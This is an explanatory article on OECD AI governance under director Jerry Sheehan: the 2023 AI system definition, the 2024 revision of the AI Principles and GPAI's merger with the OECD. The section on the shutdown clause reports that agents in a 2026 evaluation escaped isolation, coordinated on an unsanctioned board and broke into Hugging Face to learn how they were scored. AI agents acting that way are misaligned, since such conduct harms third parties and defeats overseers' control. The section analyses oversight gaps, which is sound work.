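# Jerry Sheehan and the OECD's work on artificial intelligence since 2023

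## Sheehan's career, the director's role and his case for compatible AI rules

Jerry Sheehan is an American science policy official who leads the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation (the STI directorate) at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD is a Paris-based body of 38 member countries that produces analysis and mostly non-binding standards. Its main standard on artificial intelligence is the Recommendation on AI, which governments adopted in 2019 and revised in 2023 and 2024. The Recommendation contains the AI Principles, which consist of five values for trustworthy AI, such as transparency and accountability, and five policy recommendations to governments.

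Sheehan has held the post since July 2023, so both revisions fall within his tenure. In 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, until then a separate group of governments, joined with the OECD's AI work, and in 2025 the OECD launched a public questionnaire for companies that develop advanced AI. None of this is binding, but it matters because legislators borrow from it. As Sheehan told the magazine Japan SPOTLIGHT in March 2024, the European Union put the OECD's revised definition of an "AI system" into its AI Act, which binds companies. The OECD staff who work on such texts report to him.

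### From open science to the OECD

Sheehan's official OECD biography, *Jerry Sheehan*, lists a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and a master's in technology and policy, both from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He worked at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions, and at the National Academy of Sciences, where he directed expert studies of computing and internet policy. The National Library of Medicine commissioned two of these studies, both on health data. According to the library (2006), the first became a blueprint for the security rules under HIPAA, the US law that covers the privacy of medical records.

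Sheehan first worked at the OECD from 2000 to 2006, as a senior economist. He coordinated its flagship *Science, Technology and Industry Outlook* and studied business research spending, patent licensing and technology transfer. In September 2006 he moved to the National Library of Medicine, part of the US National Institutes of Health, and by 2023 he was its deputy director for policy and external affairs. Much of his work there concerned open science, meaning public access to the papers and data that governments pay for. He also served twice in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, again working largely on open science, and co-chaired the federal government's open science subcommittee.

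The National Library of Medicine announced his departure for Paris on 20 April 2023. In the notice, *Jerry Sheehan, Deputy Director of Policy and External Affairs* (2023), the library credited him with guiding its part in policies on public access, genomic data sharing and research data management. The notice does not mention AI, and the OECD's biography lists no AI work from before 2023, though the computing studies come close. His earlier experience of the OECD was probably more useful for the new job. He had been on its staff and had chaired its Working Party on Innovation and Technology Policy, one of the groups in which government delegates review what the staff produce.

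Sheehan became director in July 2023, according to *Jerry Sheehan*, a speaker biography from the telecoms trade fair MWC Barcelona. He succeeded Andrew Wyckoff, who had also worked at the Office of Technology Assessment, as well as at the National Science Foundation and the Brookings Institution, according to the think tank Bruegel's *Andrew W. Wyckoff*.

Sheehan still appears to be director in December 2026. The OECD's biography listed him as director in July 2026, and there is no public sign of a successor, though nothing dated December confirms that he remains. *Director*, the OECD's 2026 advertisement for the head of its employment directorate, offers a three-year contract with the possibility of renewal. If Sheehan was hired on the same terms, his first contract would have ended in July 2026, a natural time for a change.

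### How the OECD makes an AI standard

An OECD standard on AI begins as a draft by experts and staff. The OECD convened a group of experts for the 2019 Recommendation, and their proposal became the basis of the AI Principles. The OECD lists Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, as the group's chair. Min also chaired the committee of governments that later put the text forward. A standing Network of Experts now advises the OECD. In 2024, Sheehan said it had more than 400 members. Governments and recognised groups for business, trade unions, civil society and internet engineers nominate members, and the OECD's permanent staff, the Secretariat, add others to balance the membership. The network is informal and has no say over whether a standard is adopted.

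Governments become involved at the second step. The Working Party on AI Governance, or AIGO, dates from 2022 and consists mainly of the national officials who run AI policy at home, according to the OECD's *About AIGO*. The earlier expert group used the same initials, which makes older documents confusing. AIGO works under the Digital Policy Committee, which was called the Committee on Digital Economy Policy until late 2023. The committee is made up of government delegates and is responsible for the AI standard. These delegates amend texts as well as approve them. Even for a background report, the OECD's 2019 *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, Perset, Nishigata and Aranda acknowledged significant "comments and amendments" from the committee's members.

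In practice, the roles of delegates and staff overlap. When a United Nations advisory body asked for comments on its plans for governing AI, the OECD (2024) said that AIGO "and its Secretariat" had prepared the reply.

The OECD Council, the governing body of member governments, adopts recommendations. It adopted the OECD's *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) at a ministerial meeting on 22 May of that year, on the committee's proposal. Revisions follow the same process. Before the 2024 update, the ministers' papers included a report by the OECD (2024) that charted governments' views on the main opportunities and risks of advanced AI and showed a proposed new description of an AI system's life cycle next to the existing one.

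Applying the Recommendation is then up to its Adherents, the governments (OECD members or not) and the European Union that have signed up to it. Sheehan told Japan SPOTLIGHT, "we don't have formal enforcement mechanisms." The OECD uses peer review instead. Countries describe their AI strategies in its public database, the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, and the delegates review the Recommendation about every five years, asking where governments struggle to apply it and what has gone out of date. A government that ignores a Principle risks some embarrassment in front of its peers. Courts and fines can enforce OECD language only when a legislature writes it into its own law.

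### What the director decides

Sheehan has no vote at any of these stages. He has influence at the beginning, through the staff who write drafts and prepare the meetings where governments discuss them.

The head of the directorate's AI division, one level below him, handles the day-to-day work. The OECD's *Head of Division*, a job advertisement from late 2024, shows how much the Secretariat does. The successful candidate would run a team of about 20, contribute to drafts, decide how to allocate resources and which low-priority work to drop, and "build consensus" among delegates. The candidate would also "manage" AIGO, which formally oversees the OECD's AI work. The two arrangements are compatible because someone has to set agendas and circulate papers, but whoever does so has some power over what governments argue about.

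A director has that power over a whole directorate. According to the OECD's 2026 advertisement for the employment post, the director shapes the work programme with member countries, recruits and manages staff, represents the organisation abroad and advises on its contributions to the G7 and G20. If Sheehan's duties are similar, he can move staff from one project to another and send back a draft before any government sees it. He cannot adopt a standard, amend one that the Council has adopted, or make a country follow one.

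As a director, Sheehan reports to the Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann. The OECD has in the past put science, technology and innovation in the portfolio of a Deputy Secretary-General, Ulrik Knudsen. Cormann speaks for the organisation at large events, as he did at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 (Digital Watch, *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*, 2026).

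Sheehan also inherited most of the OECD's AI bodies and tools. The OECD.AI Policy Observatory and the expert network date from 2020, and AIGO and the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems from 2022, according to a timeline in *AI Governance and the Role of the OECD* (Sheehan and Perset, 2024), a slide presentation he gave with Karine Perset, then head of the Observatory.

The acknowledgements in OECD publications are the best direct evidence of what Sheehan does with a particular text. In February 2026 the OECD (2026) published a technical paper on the OECD.AI Index, which scores how far countries have put the Recommendation into practice. In the acknowledgements, the OECD credits Sheehan and his deputy, Audrey Plonk, with "strategic direction, input and review". According to the same page, the Secretariat prepared the paper from the work of an expert group, and successive versions were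 discussed by AIGO and the Digital Policy Committee. A private charity, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, helped to pay for it. The paper carries the usual notice that its opinions are not necessarily the official views of member countries.

The Index's credit to Sheehan for "strategic direction" is weak evidence of how much he contributed. In a report prepared with the European Commission's AI Office, Russo, Hernández and colleagues credit strategic direction and editing to Perset, by then acting head of the AI division, and only "input and review" to Sheehan and Plonk. Russo, Oder and colleagues divide the credit in the same way in a companion volume. Acknowledgements routinely include a directorate's senior people, as in 2019, when Perset and colleagues thanked Wyckoff, his deputy and a division head for "leadership and oversight". The different wording may mean that Sheehan was more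 involved in the Index than in the other two reports, or it may mean very little. None of the three credits identifies anything he wrote or any choice he overruled.

### What Sheehan has said about AI

Sheehan's public record on AI is small for someone in his position, consisting mainly of one long interview, one full speech and the slides with Perset. The OECD's *Shaping the Future of AI Governance* lists him as a speaker on a panel about responsible business conduct in AI. His other slides, in *Global Cooperation in Science, Technology and Innovation for Development* (Sheehan, 2024), are about science policy in general.

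In his interview with Japan SPOTLIGHT on 28 March 2024, the more relaxed of the two main texts, Sheehan repeatedly called for balance. He said governments should put up guardrails, but "we need to be building the road itself", by which he meant funding research, developing skills and creating a policy environment in which companies will use the technology. He named misinformation, inequality and AI control over critical infrastructure among the dangers. He was fairly optimistic about jobs. Drawing on OECD surveys of about 7,000 employers and workers, he said that firms were mostly reorganising work around AI rather than cutting staff, though he acknowledged worries about the longer term. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI* (2026), which draws on new surveys in 14 countries, broadly supports that reading. It still finds no widespread displacement, but reports that early-career and low-skilled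 workers appear to be at greater risk.

When his interviewer asked whether the world needed harmonised regulation, Sheehan said a single uniform approach would be "challenging". He preferred the word "interoperable", for national rules that differ but can work together "to an extent" across borders. He saw worldwide consensus as a hope for later, because countries hold different values. The OECD works first with governments that share its approach, then talks to others on particular issues. A year later he made the case for interoperable rules.

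### The case for compatible rules

Sheehan spoke at the AI Standards Hub Global Summit on 17 March 2025, a meeting on how technical standards for AI relate to regulation. In *Jerry Sheehan’s speech at AI Standards Hub Global Summit*, Sheehan (2025) began with the economy, saying that only 8% of firms in the OECD area used AI in 2023, most of them large or in the information technology sector. He said governments must make their rules more certain and consistent if AI is to spread.

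Sheehan does not see a single law for everyone as a realistic option. AI is used in finance, medicine and schools, and the risks differ in each. AI systems also differ in design, training data and users, and countries differ in history and economic priorities. Yet the systems cross borders. A company may build one in one country, train it on data from another and sell it in a third. He therefore argues that rules have to differ but remain compatible.

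Technical standards are supposed to help make different countries' AI rules compatible. They are detailed specifications of what a business must do to comply with a more general law, and the EU AI Act relies on them heavily. Sheehan thinks they work only if governments first agree on basic concepts, such as what counts as AI or an "AI incident" (roughly, a case in which an AI system causes harm). Governments also need common frameworks for sorting AI systems by type and risk, and common expectations of responsible business conduct. Without that groundwork, he warned, standard-setting could end up "reinforcing regulatory fragmentation rather than preventing it." The OECD's job is to supply the groundwork, and it explicitly aims for "compatibility between legal frameworks" rather than full harmonisation.

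Two of Sheehan's facts need correcting, though neither error damages his argument. He described the new definition of an AI system as part of the update of the Principles "last year" (2024), but the Council had adopted it in November 2023, as his own slides with Perset stated. He also listed the US National AI Initiative Act among the laws that the OECD definition had informed. That act became law in January 2021, before the new definition existed, so the claim can be true only of the original 2019 wording.

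The 8% figure is a bigger problem. It was more than a year old when he used it and is a poor guide to how many firms use AI at the end of 2026. It also supports his case less than he suggests. Low adoption is a reason to worry about inconsistent rules only if those rules hold firms back, and Sheehan gave no evidence that they do. In the Japan SPOTLIGHT interview, he had explained the gap between firms differently, saying that those that adopt AI successfully tend to have more skilled employees and better digital infrastructure. Compatible rules would not provide a small manufacturer with the data specialist it lacks.

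Even if differing rules do impose serious costs, shared terms would remove only some of them. Take a company that sells software in three countries for ranking job applicants. The first country requires an outside audit before sale, and the second requires a report whenever the software causes harm. The third has no AI law and leaves complaints to the courts under general consumer law. If all three define an AI system alike, the company has to establish only once that its product is AI, which could save it from paying lawyers in each country to argue about whether the rules apply. It would still have to pass the audit in the first country, file reports in the second and risk lawsuits in the third.

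These rules are now compatible in the weak sense that the company can obey all of them together, though it could also have done that with three different definitions, at somewhat greater expense. In a stronger sense, rules are compatible when work done for one regulator counts with the next, so that an audit in the first country satisfies the regulator in the second. This stronger compatibility would remove the "significant compliance costs" and "barriers to cross-border deployment" of which Sheehan warned. It requires governments to agree on what companies must prove and to trust one another's checks. A common vocabulary helps them negotiate such an agreement but does not replace it, and Sheehan proposed no mechanism for such mutual recognition.

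The duties differed widely in April 2024, when Sheehan's slides included a draft table of national rules. In it, he and Perset compared the EU's planned AI Act, which had administrative fines and a new oversight board, with the US approach of relying on existing authorities, the courts and a consumer-protection statute of 1914. Britain left matters to its sectoral regulators, and China had its Cyberspace Administration. Standards differed too. European bodies were writing their own, while the US had a risk management framework from its standards institute, NIST. That difference is awkward for Sheehan's scheme, because common standards are the part that could let one set of tests serve several regulators.

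His case is stronger where governments already want similar things, and incident reporting is his best example. The EU AI Act makes some reporting compulsory, and other jurisdictions may follow. If they all define an incident the same way and ask for the same details, a company can send one report to several authorities, and the authorities can compare the reports they receive. The OECD had published a common format for such reports the month before the speech. NIST's framework also supports his case. By his account, it built on the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, so in this instance at least, a national framework followed an OECD one, as he recommends.

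The other evidence he offered was mostly counts of what the OECD has collected: over 1,000 policies in the Observatory, and almost a thousand tools and more than 100 technical metrics in a catalogue of methods for checking that AI is trustworthy. A better test would be whether any company has had less work to do in a second country because of what it had already done in the first, but Sheehan reported no such case.

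The case is as much the organisation's as Sheehan's. At the same summit a year later, Sara Rendtorff-Smith, who now heads the OECD's AI division, called standards the "quiet infrastructure of innovation", according to *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* (2026), a report by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

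## The 2023 definition of an AI system and the 2024 update of the AI Principles

Sheehan's case for compatible rules depends on governments defining basic terms the same way, and lawmakers have copied the OECD's definition of an "AI system" almost word for word. Expert sessions on the current wording began in November 2022, eight months before he became director. According to the background notes in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Digital Policy Committee approved a draft on 16 October 2023, in a joint session with AIGO, and the Council adopted it on 8 November. On 15 December, the committee approved an explanatory memorandum, which the OECD (2024) published the following March.

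### How the wording changed

The definition determines which systems the AI Principles apply to. Both versions describe a machine-based system whose outputs affect its surroundings, but they differ in five main ways.

| 2019 | 2023 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Some systems have goals that nobody wrote down |
| No mention of input | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | To stress the role of input, which people or machines may provide |
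| "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | adds "content" | To make clear that the Recommendation applies to generative AI |
| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | For clarity, and to match other international texts |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems go on changing after release |

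Dropping "human-defined" from the description of a system's objectives made the most difference. *What is AI?* (2024), an OECD post that summarises the memorandum, gives the example of a driving system with a rule to stop at red lights. The rule's purpose, to obey the law and avoid accidents, is not stated in the program. A large language model learns to imitate human text, and its engineers may not know what objectives are implicit in the data. The OECD still holds that a system's objectives always trace back to a human who started its development, but it accepts that some systems develop their own sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems.

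Engineers normally use "infers" for the step in which a finished system turns an input into an output, but the OECD also uses it for the building phase, when developers derive a model from data or from knowledge that people supply. A system can therefore qualify as an AI system because of how it was built, even if it applies a fixed formula once in use.

The definition's reference to adaptiveness matters mainly to regulators. A speech recogniser that adjusts to its owner's voice, for example, is no longer quite the system its maker tested. The OECD points out that learning after launch can invalidate an earlier safety assurance, so a regulator would need assurances about every future version. It suggests building automated tests into the learning process but expects them to help only "to some extent".

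### Three systems under the definition

A diagnostic program that applies rules written by doctors counts as AI under the OECD text because it reasons from those rules to a conclusion about a patient. The OECD includes such systems even when people supply all the knowledge. The OECD's own example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Engineers gave it the rules of chess, and its good moves came largely from reasoning about how the game might continue. A payroll program that multiplies hours by wages also follows hand-written rules, but it hardly "infers" how to calculate pay. The OECD concedes that there is "no clear red line" between the two kinds of program.

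An employer might instead rank job applicants with a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula. The formula scores each applicant on a few facts, such as qualifications and years of experience, and a computer sets the weight of each fact from past hiring decisions. This is also an AI system, because it derives its weights from data and its recommendations affect who gets an interview. The OECD lists "simple classifiers" among its examples and says the definition covers systems ranging from simple to complex.

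A language-model agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as writing and running code, clearly meets the definition. It has implicit objectives from its training and explicit ones from its user, produces content and decisions, and acts on a virtual environment. The definition does not require a system to keep learning after release. It covers both the agent and the hiring formula but does not indicate which is more dangerous.

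### Nearly the same words in European law

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act uses almost the same definition. One difference is that it keeps the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had just removed from its own. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which became final on 29 July of that year, an AI system must have some autonomy but need not be adaptive. Even a system that needs a person to type in every input has enough autonomy if it produces the output by itself.

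Recital 12, an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act, excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission also excludes some systems that speed up mathematical optimisation, use classical rules of thumb to solve problems, or make very simple predictions.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the language-model agent is an AI system. So is the diagnostic program, since the guidelines give early medical expert systems as an example. But they exclude a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by preset rules. Deep Blue essentially worked this way, so the OECD's illustration of AI appears to fall outside the EU's version of the OECD's definition. The hiring formula is harder to classify. The Commission lists logistic regression among well-established methods that do not go beyond "basic data processing", but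 it does so in a passage about optimisation. An employer would be unwise to rely on that passage. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

Critics can fairly object that the OECD definition covers too much. The OECD replies that users may need extra criteria to narrow it for a particular context, and that a simple system can still be risky. This is a good answer for a non-binding standard. A crude formula that wrongly denies people public benefits may do far more harm than a sophisticated chess engine, so it makes sense to define AI broadly and then regulate particular uses. The EU mostly does this, and the Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the AI Act. In *EU*, a commentary published by Conventus Law, the law firm Linklaters complains that the guidelines leave "plenty of grey" but doubts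 that this matters much in practice, because the technology in heavily regulated uses will often clearly be AI.

The hiring formula is an exception, because the Act treats some AI used in recruitment as high-risk, so whether a formula counts as AI can decide whether strict duties apply. And if each government narrows the definition in its own way, companies lose the modest benefit that a shared definition offered under Sheehan's scheme, which was being able to assume that a product that counts as AI in one country also counts as AI in another.

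The 2024 AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, also takes its definition from the OECD's revised text, partly to harmonise terms across countries. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) allows parties to specify the definition further in their own law, but "without limiting its scope". The EU has signed the convention, according to the legal commentary *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU's exclusions for chess programs and simple predictors may be hard to reconcile with the condition on scope.

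### What the five-year review found

For the first five-year review of the Recommendation, in 2024, the OECD drew on its database of national policies, two earlier progress reports and a questionnaire sent to AIGO delegates in December 2023. The database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them from the EU and the 46 governments that had then signed up to the Recommendation. Of those governments, 41 had a national AI strategy, while only a few countries worldwide had one in 2017.

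The questionnaire asked what made the Principles hard to apply, whether they were still relevant and how governments had publicised them. It also asked delegates to choose the top five opportunities and the top five risks of generative AI from a list. Seventeen answered the question on opportunities, and productivity came first, closely followed by healthcare and by innovation and entrepreneurship. The OECD reports seven respondents on risks, possibly a misprint for seventeen. Most of them chose cybersecurity threats, disinformation, bias and safety. Either number is well under half of the Adherents, so the results are a weak guide to what the group as a whole believed.

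In their written answers, some governments found the Principles too general to turn into practical measures, and several thought the Principles would not control AI's risks without regulation. One wanted more work on whether the Principles were effective at all, particularly against risks from the most advanced systems.

The OECD nevertheless found "progress by Adherents" on all ten Principles. Its evidence consists mostly of programmes and laws, many of them reported by the governments themselves. Some cannot have resulted from the Recommendation. Under transparency, for example, the OECD lists a French law of 2016 on government algorithms and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, both older than the Principles. The review shows that governments were active in the areas the Principles cover, but the OECD did not test whether AI systems had become safer or fairer as a result.

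### The revision of 3 May 2024

The committee approved a revised text on 4 April 2024, and ministers adopted it on 3 May. Forty-seven jurisdictions, including the EU, endorsed the Principles at that point, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* (2024).

Several changes responded to generative AI. Developers and users should now guard against intentional and unintentional misuse, as well as uses outside a system's intended purpose. They should also address misinformation and disinformation "amplified by AI" while respecting freedom of expression. A separate clause calls for mechanisms to strengthen information integrity, but only "where technically feasible". The OECD uses the term "information integrity" to mean people's ability to obtain accurate and varied information.

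The 2024 update made the disclosure rules broader but, in one respect, weaker. Organisations should now explain a system's capabilities and limitations, and their explanation to people affected by an output should also cover the sources of its data. But they need to give that explanation only "where feasible and useful", so a bank that finds its lending model hard to explain has more room to refuse. Under the 2019 text, people harmed by a decision were also supposed to receive "plain and easy-to-understand information" with which to challenge it. They should still receive information for a challenge, but the requirement that it be plain now appears only in the clause with the new qualification.

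The OECD moved the duties to keep records and manage risks from the safety principle to the accountability principle because they apply to every principle. It also added responsible business conduct, which includes working with suppliers and users to deal with risks, and mentioned risks to labour and intellectual property rights. It changed "bias" to "harmful bias" because it was concerned with bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination.

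The updated Principles explicitly mention environmental sustainability, after a review drew attention to the energy and water that AI computing consumes. They do not limit this consumption or require companies to report it. The main addition to the recommendations for governments was a call to co-operate on "interoperable governance and policy environments", the idea that Sheehan defended in his speech the following year. The Principles also recommend that governments support open-source tools and consider social protection for workers displaced by AI.

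### The shutdown clause and the Hugging Face break-in

Clause 1.4(b) is the most important addition for advanced AI. It calls for mechanisms to ensure that systems that risk undue harm or show "undesired behaviour" can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". In the 2024 review, the OECD traced the idea to discussions about humans losing control of AI, a key topic at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Yet *Evolving with innovation* described the Principles as dealing with tangible risks "rather than hypothetical scenarios".

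In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of the independent evaluator METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, describes an attack that lasted several days. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) says that coordinating let the agents pursue goals that no single agent could reach.

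The clause applies even though the agents were being tested, because the Recommendation counts testing as part of an AI system's life cycle. The clause does not specify who must provide the mechanisms, but the Recommendation elsewhere calls on everyone with an active role in a system's life cycle to apply the Principles according to that role. OpenAI was running the agents, so the responsibility is mainly OpenAI's. The US government, as an Adherent, should promote and implement the same principle.

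To override the agents, OpenAI would have needed a way to halt their runs or cut their network access during the attack. Stopping a single agent would have achieved little against 700 working together, so the mechanism had to reach the whole group and its message board. The clause does not address groups of agents. Repair would mean closing the agents' communication route and correcting whatever in their training or test conditions led them to attack. If that failed, OpenAI would have to retire the model.

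A shutdown mechanism is also useless until somebody notices that it is needed. The length of the attack suggests that OpenAI either detected it late or failed to stop it promptly. Clause 1.4(b) contains no duty to detect bad behaviour and no time limit for responding to it. Other clauses on human oversight and continuous risk management partly fill this gap, but are equally general. OpenAI seems to have done better on record-keeping, since the investigators could hardly have described the agents' reasoning without detailed logs.

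If OpenAI did not comply with the clause, the OECD cannot penalise it. Delegates could discuss the case in their next review, due by May 2029. Later reviews may be up to ten years apart.

California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

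### Copied words and changed conduct

The OECD's influence is easiest to find where others have borrowed its wording. The Council of Europe's drafters adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system, and also its simplified description of the system's life cycle while that was still a proposal. The US standards institute NIST was already using a similar description, so the OECD was partly catching up with practice in a member country. Britain and Israel drew on the OECD Principles for their own cross-sector principles, and South Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye did so in their national strategies. The Global Partnership on AI also uses the OECD Principles as its basis.

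It is harder to show that the Principles have changed conduct. The best examples in the 2024 review are rules that require specific actions from public bodies. Dutch authorities must assess the effect of their algorithms on fundamental rights, and Canadian federal institutions must publish an impact assessment before they launch an automated decision system. But the OECD did not show that either rule exists because of the Principles. Two other prominent examples in the review have not lasted. President Trump revoked the 2023 US executive order on AI in January 2025, and Canada's proposed AI law lapsed the same month.

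Governments had asked in the review for guidance on due diligence, the checks a company makes for harm in its own operations and supply chain. The OECD followed up with this guidance for AI in 2026. It could affect companies more directly than another national strategy would, if they use it.

In September 2023, an expert group began work with Oxford's Saïd Business School on the OECD.AI Index, which scores countries. The OECD said in 2024 that the Index would build on the Observatory's data about AI trends and its database of national policies. These data can show which governments have adopted policies and where research, investment and skills are growing, but they are much less suited to showing whether a developer can stop several hundred agents in the middle of an attack.

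## How the Global Partnership on AI was joined to the OECD

Until mid-2024, governments discussed AI at the OECD in two separate groups. Delegates to AIGO worked on the OECD's own standard and reports. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), founded in 2020, had 29 members and its own ministerial meetings and experts, though the OECD hosted its secretariat. The two groups combined in July 2024, keeping GPAI's name and the OECD's staff and rules.

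GPAI began as a Canadian plan for an International Panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel. France soon took it up. The United States stayed out at first and then joined as a founding member, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The first Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel, so the name changed. The administration also favoured a secretariat at the OECD, close to the work on the AI Principles.

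Canada and France had wanted an independent institution, and they kept control of most of the substantive work. Centres in Paris and Montreal, which opened in June and July 2020, oversaw the expert groups on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. Japan opened a third centre in Tokyo on 1 July 2024, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, two days before ministers announced the merger.

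### An agreement that ran out

The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Members tried and failed to negotiate a replacement that year, so they extended the agreement by six months, to 30 June 2024. At their New Delhi meeting in December 2023, ministers were still pledging to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity". GPAI (2024) repeated that phrase in the New Delhi Declaration announcing the merger.

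A working group, initially of 18 members, met five times between January and May 2024 to decide GPAI's future. On 7 March it gave GPAI's Executive Council a choice between keeping the existing structure and finding a secretariat outside the OECD, or creating a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Council chose the joint body at the same meeting. An important reason was probably that the first option would have left members less than four months to find a new host and the money to pay for it.

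A concept note of 26 June (GPAI, 2024) set out the new body's structure, membership and budget. GPAI's secretariat, which the OECD hosted, drafted the note at the members' request. The Executive Council approved it the same day and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as approval. The hosting arrangement expired on 30 June.

GPAI's members made the decision, and ministers announced it in New Delhi on 3 July, with India's Jitin Prasada in the chair. Sheehan attended, according to Rediff's *GPAI Reaches Consensus on Future Vision*. The programme for the next summit, in Belgrade in December, listed him with Serbia's science minister for the closing session.

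### The new machinery

| Body | Who takes part | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers from all members | Gives broad direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions |
| Plenary | Delegates from all members | Approves the work programme, budget, reports and new members |
| Steering Group | Some governments, the EU, outside groups, the centres and expert co-chairs | Prepares proposals but decides nothing |
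| Expert community | Specialists from GPAI's and the OECD's former networks | Advises and contributes to projects |
| Centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo | Nationally funded institutes | Run practical projects and observe the Plenary |
| Secretariat | OECD staff | Drafts documents and organises meetings |

Business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community can speak in the Plenary, but only governments make its decisions, by consensus. The expert community now has over 500 members, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

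A report starts as an item in the work programme. The Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts, takes it to the Steering Group for comment and, after any revision, submits it to the Plenary. The Secretariat then writes the full report in consultation with the experts and submits it to the Plenary, which can ask for changes or approve it for public release. The OECD publishes the approved report with both logos. Delegates receive papers three weeks before a meeting, and the Plenary usually meets twice a year, so a report will take at least several months if the Plenary considers both the outline and the full text in person. Members can shorten the process by approving texts in writing between meetings.

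The project on AI agents took much longer. It was in the draft work programme that delegates saw in November 2024, with the Tokyo centre in charge. Seven months later the Secretariat was still preparing the launch, according to the *Report on the Tokyo Center’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025) by NICT, the Japanese research institute that hosts the centre. In November 2025 the centre presented its plan for collecting examples of agents in use, and experts asked for a wider range of countries and subjects. In June 2026, 19 months after delegates saw the draft programme, the centre's head, Yuko Harayama, presented the Plenary with findings from interviews with companies and other organisations, according to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Centre’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026).

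Experts and centres can also start projects outside the work programme. They inform members through the Secretariat, and members have three weeks to comment. These projects carry a separate "affiliated" brand and receive nothing from GPAI's budget.

### Forty-four countries on an equal footing

The merged partnership opened with 44 countries, which the OECD counts as its own 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Serbia, Senegal and Singapore. The EU also takes part.

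GPAI's membership differs from the list of 47 Adherents that the Recommendation on AI had in May 2024. A government can adhere to the Recommendation without joining GPAI, which charges dues and admits new members only by consensus. At first, a country could also enter the merged body without adhering to the Recommendation if it had accepted an annex to GPAI's founding terms that copied the Principles word for word. New members must now adhere to the Recommendation itself.

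Ministers promised all members an "equal footing", which the concept note defines as "no distinctions or disparities between members in any aspect" of the partnership's operation. Under the note, GPAI follows the OECD's rules of procedure and financial regulations. Members may agree on their own working methods, but only by consensus.

The promise holds within the Plenary, because Senegal can block a decision as easily as Germany can. Members also made citizens of all GPAI countries eligible for jobs on the Secretariat's AI staff. Every pair of chairs so far has included one country from outside the OECD: India in 2024, Serbia in 2025 and Singapore in 2026.

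OECD members and other countries are least equal in funding. OECD members fund most of the Secretariat through the organisation's core budget, while other countries each pay EUR 20,000 a year, much less than the EUR 54,000 that the concept note gives as the contribution to the old secretariat. The six original non-OECD countries therefore contribute EUR 120,000 in total, only a few per cent of the five to seven million dollars a year that Brookings estimates a new international body needs at a minimum. The Plenary approves GPAI's budget, but on the understanding that it will "ultimately" form part of the OECD's overall budget, which the OECD's own members adopt. India can therefore debate GPAI's spending in the Plenary but cannot vote on the overall budget that funds it.

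India also does not gain a vote on the AI Principles. The Plenary can approve reports and guidance that influence the next revision, but the OECD Council still has to adopt that revision.

Members noticed these problems during the negotiations. In June 2024 one member, which the concept note does not name, obtained extra language on equal footing and control of the budget. Others wanted the role of the support centres spelled out. Public criticism from governments is harder to find, perhaps because each side could describe the deal in its own way. According to Firstpost, India's IT ministry had negotiated for six months to bring OECD countries into GPAI and give the Global South a larger role. By that account, the OECD's members were joining GPAI, although the OECD provided the staff, the rules and most of the money.

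The first Steering Group was weighted towards the OECD's side. It combined the five members of GPAI's steering committee with the 14 members of AIGO's bureau. Three sat on both, so the group had 16 members. All except India and Serbia were OECD members or the EU. The group takes no decisions, but it discusses agendas and projects before most governments see them.

A dispute over UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, showed how enlargement could narrow what members agreed on. In July 2024, GPAI's ministers reaffirmed their commitment to both the OECD's Recommendation and UNESCO's own recommendation on AI ethics. Five months later in Belgrade, someone suggested referring to the UNESCO text, but the chair declined to reopen the draft because members were "not fully aligned", according to the meeting record (GPAI, 2025). The Belgrade Declaration refers only to the OECD's Principles.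 In it, GPAI (2024) also confirmed that the merged body would be called simply GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

### Brookings's diagnosis

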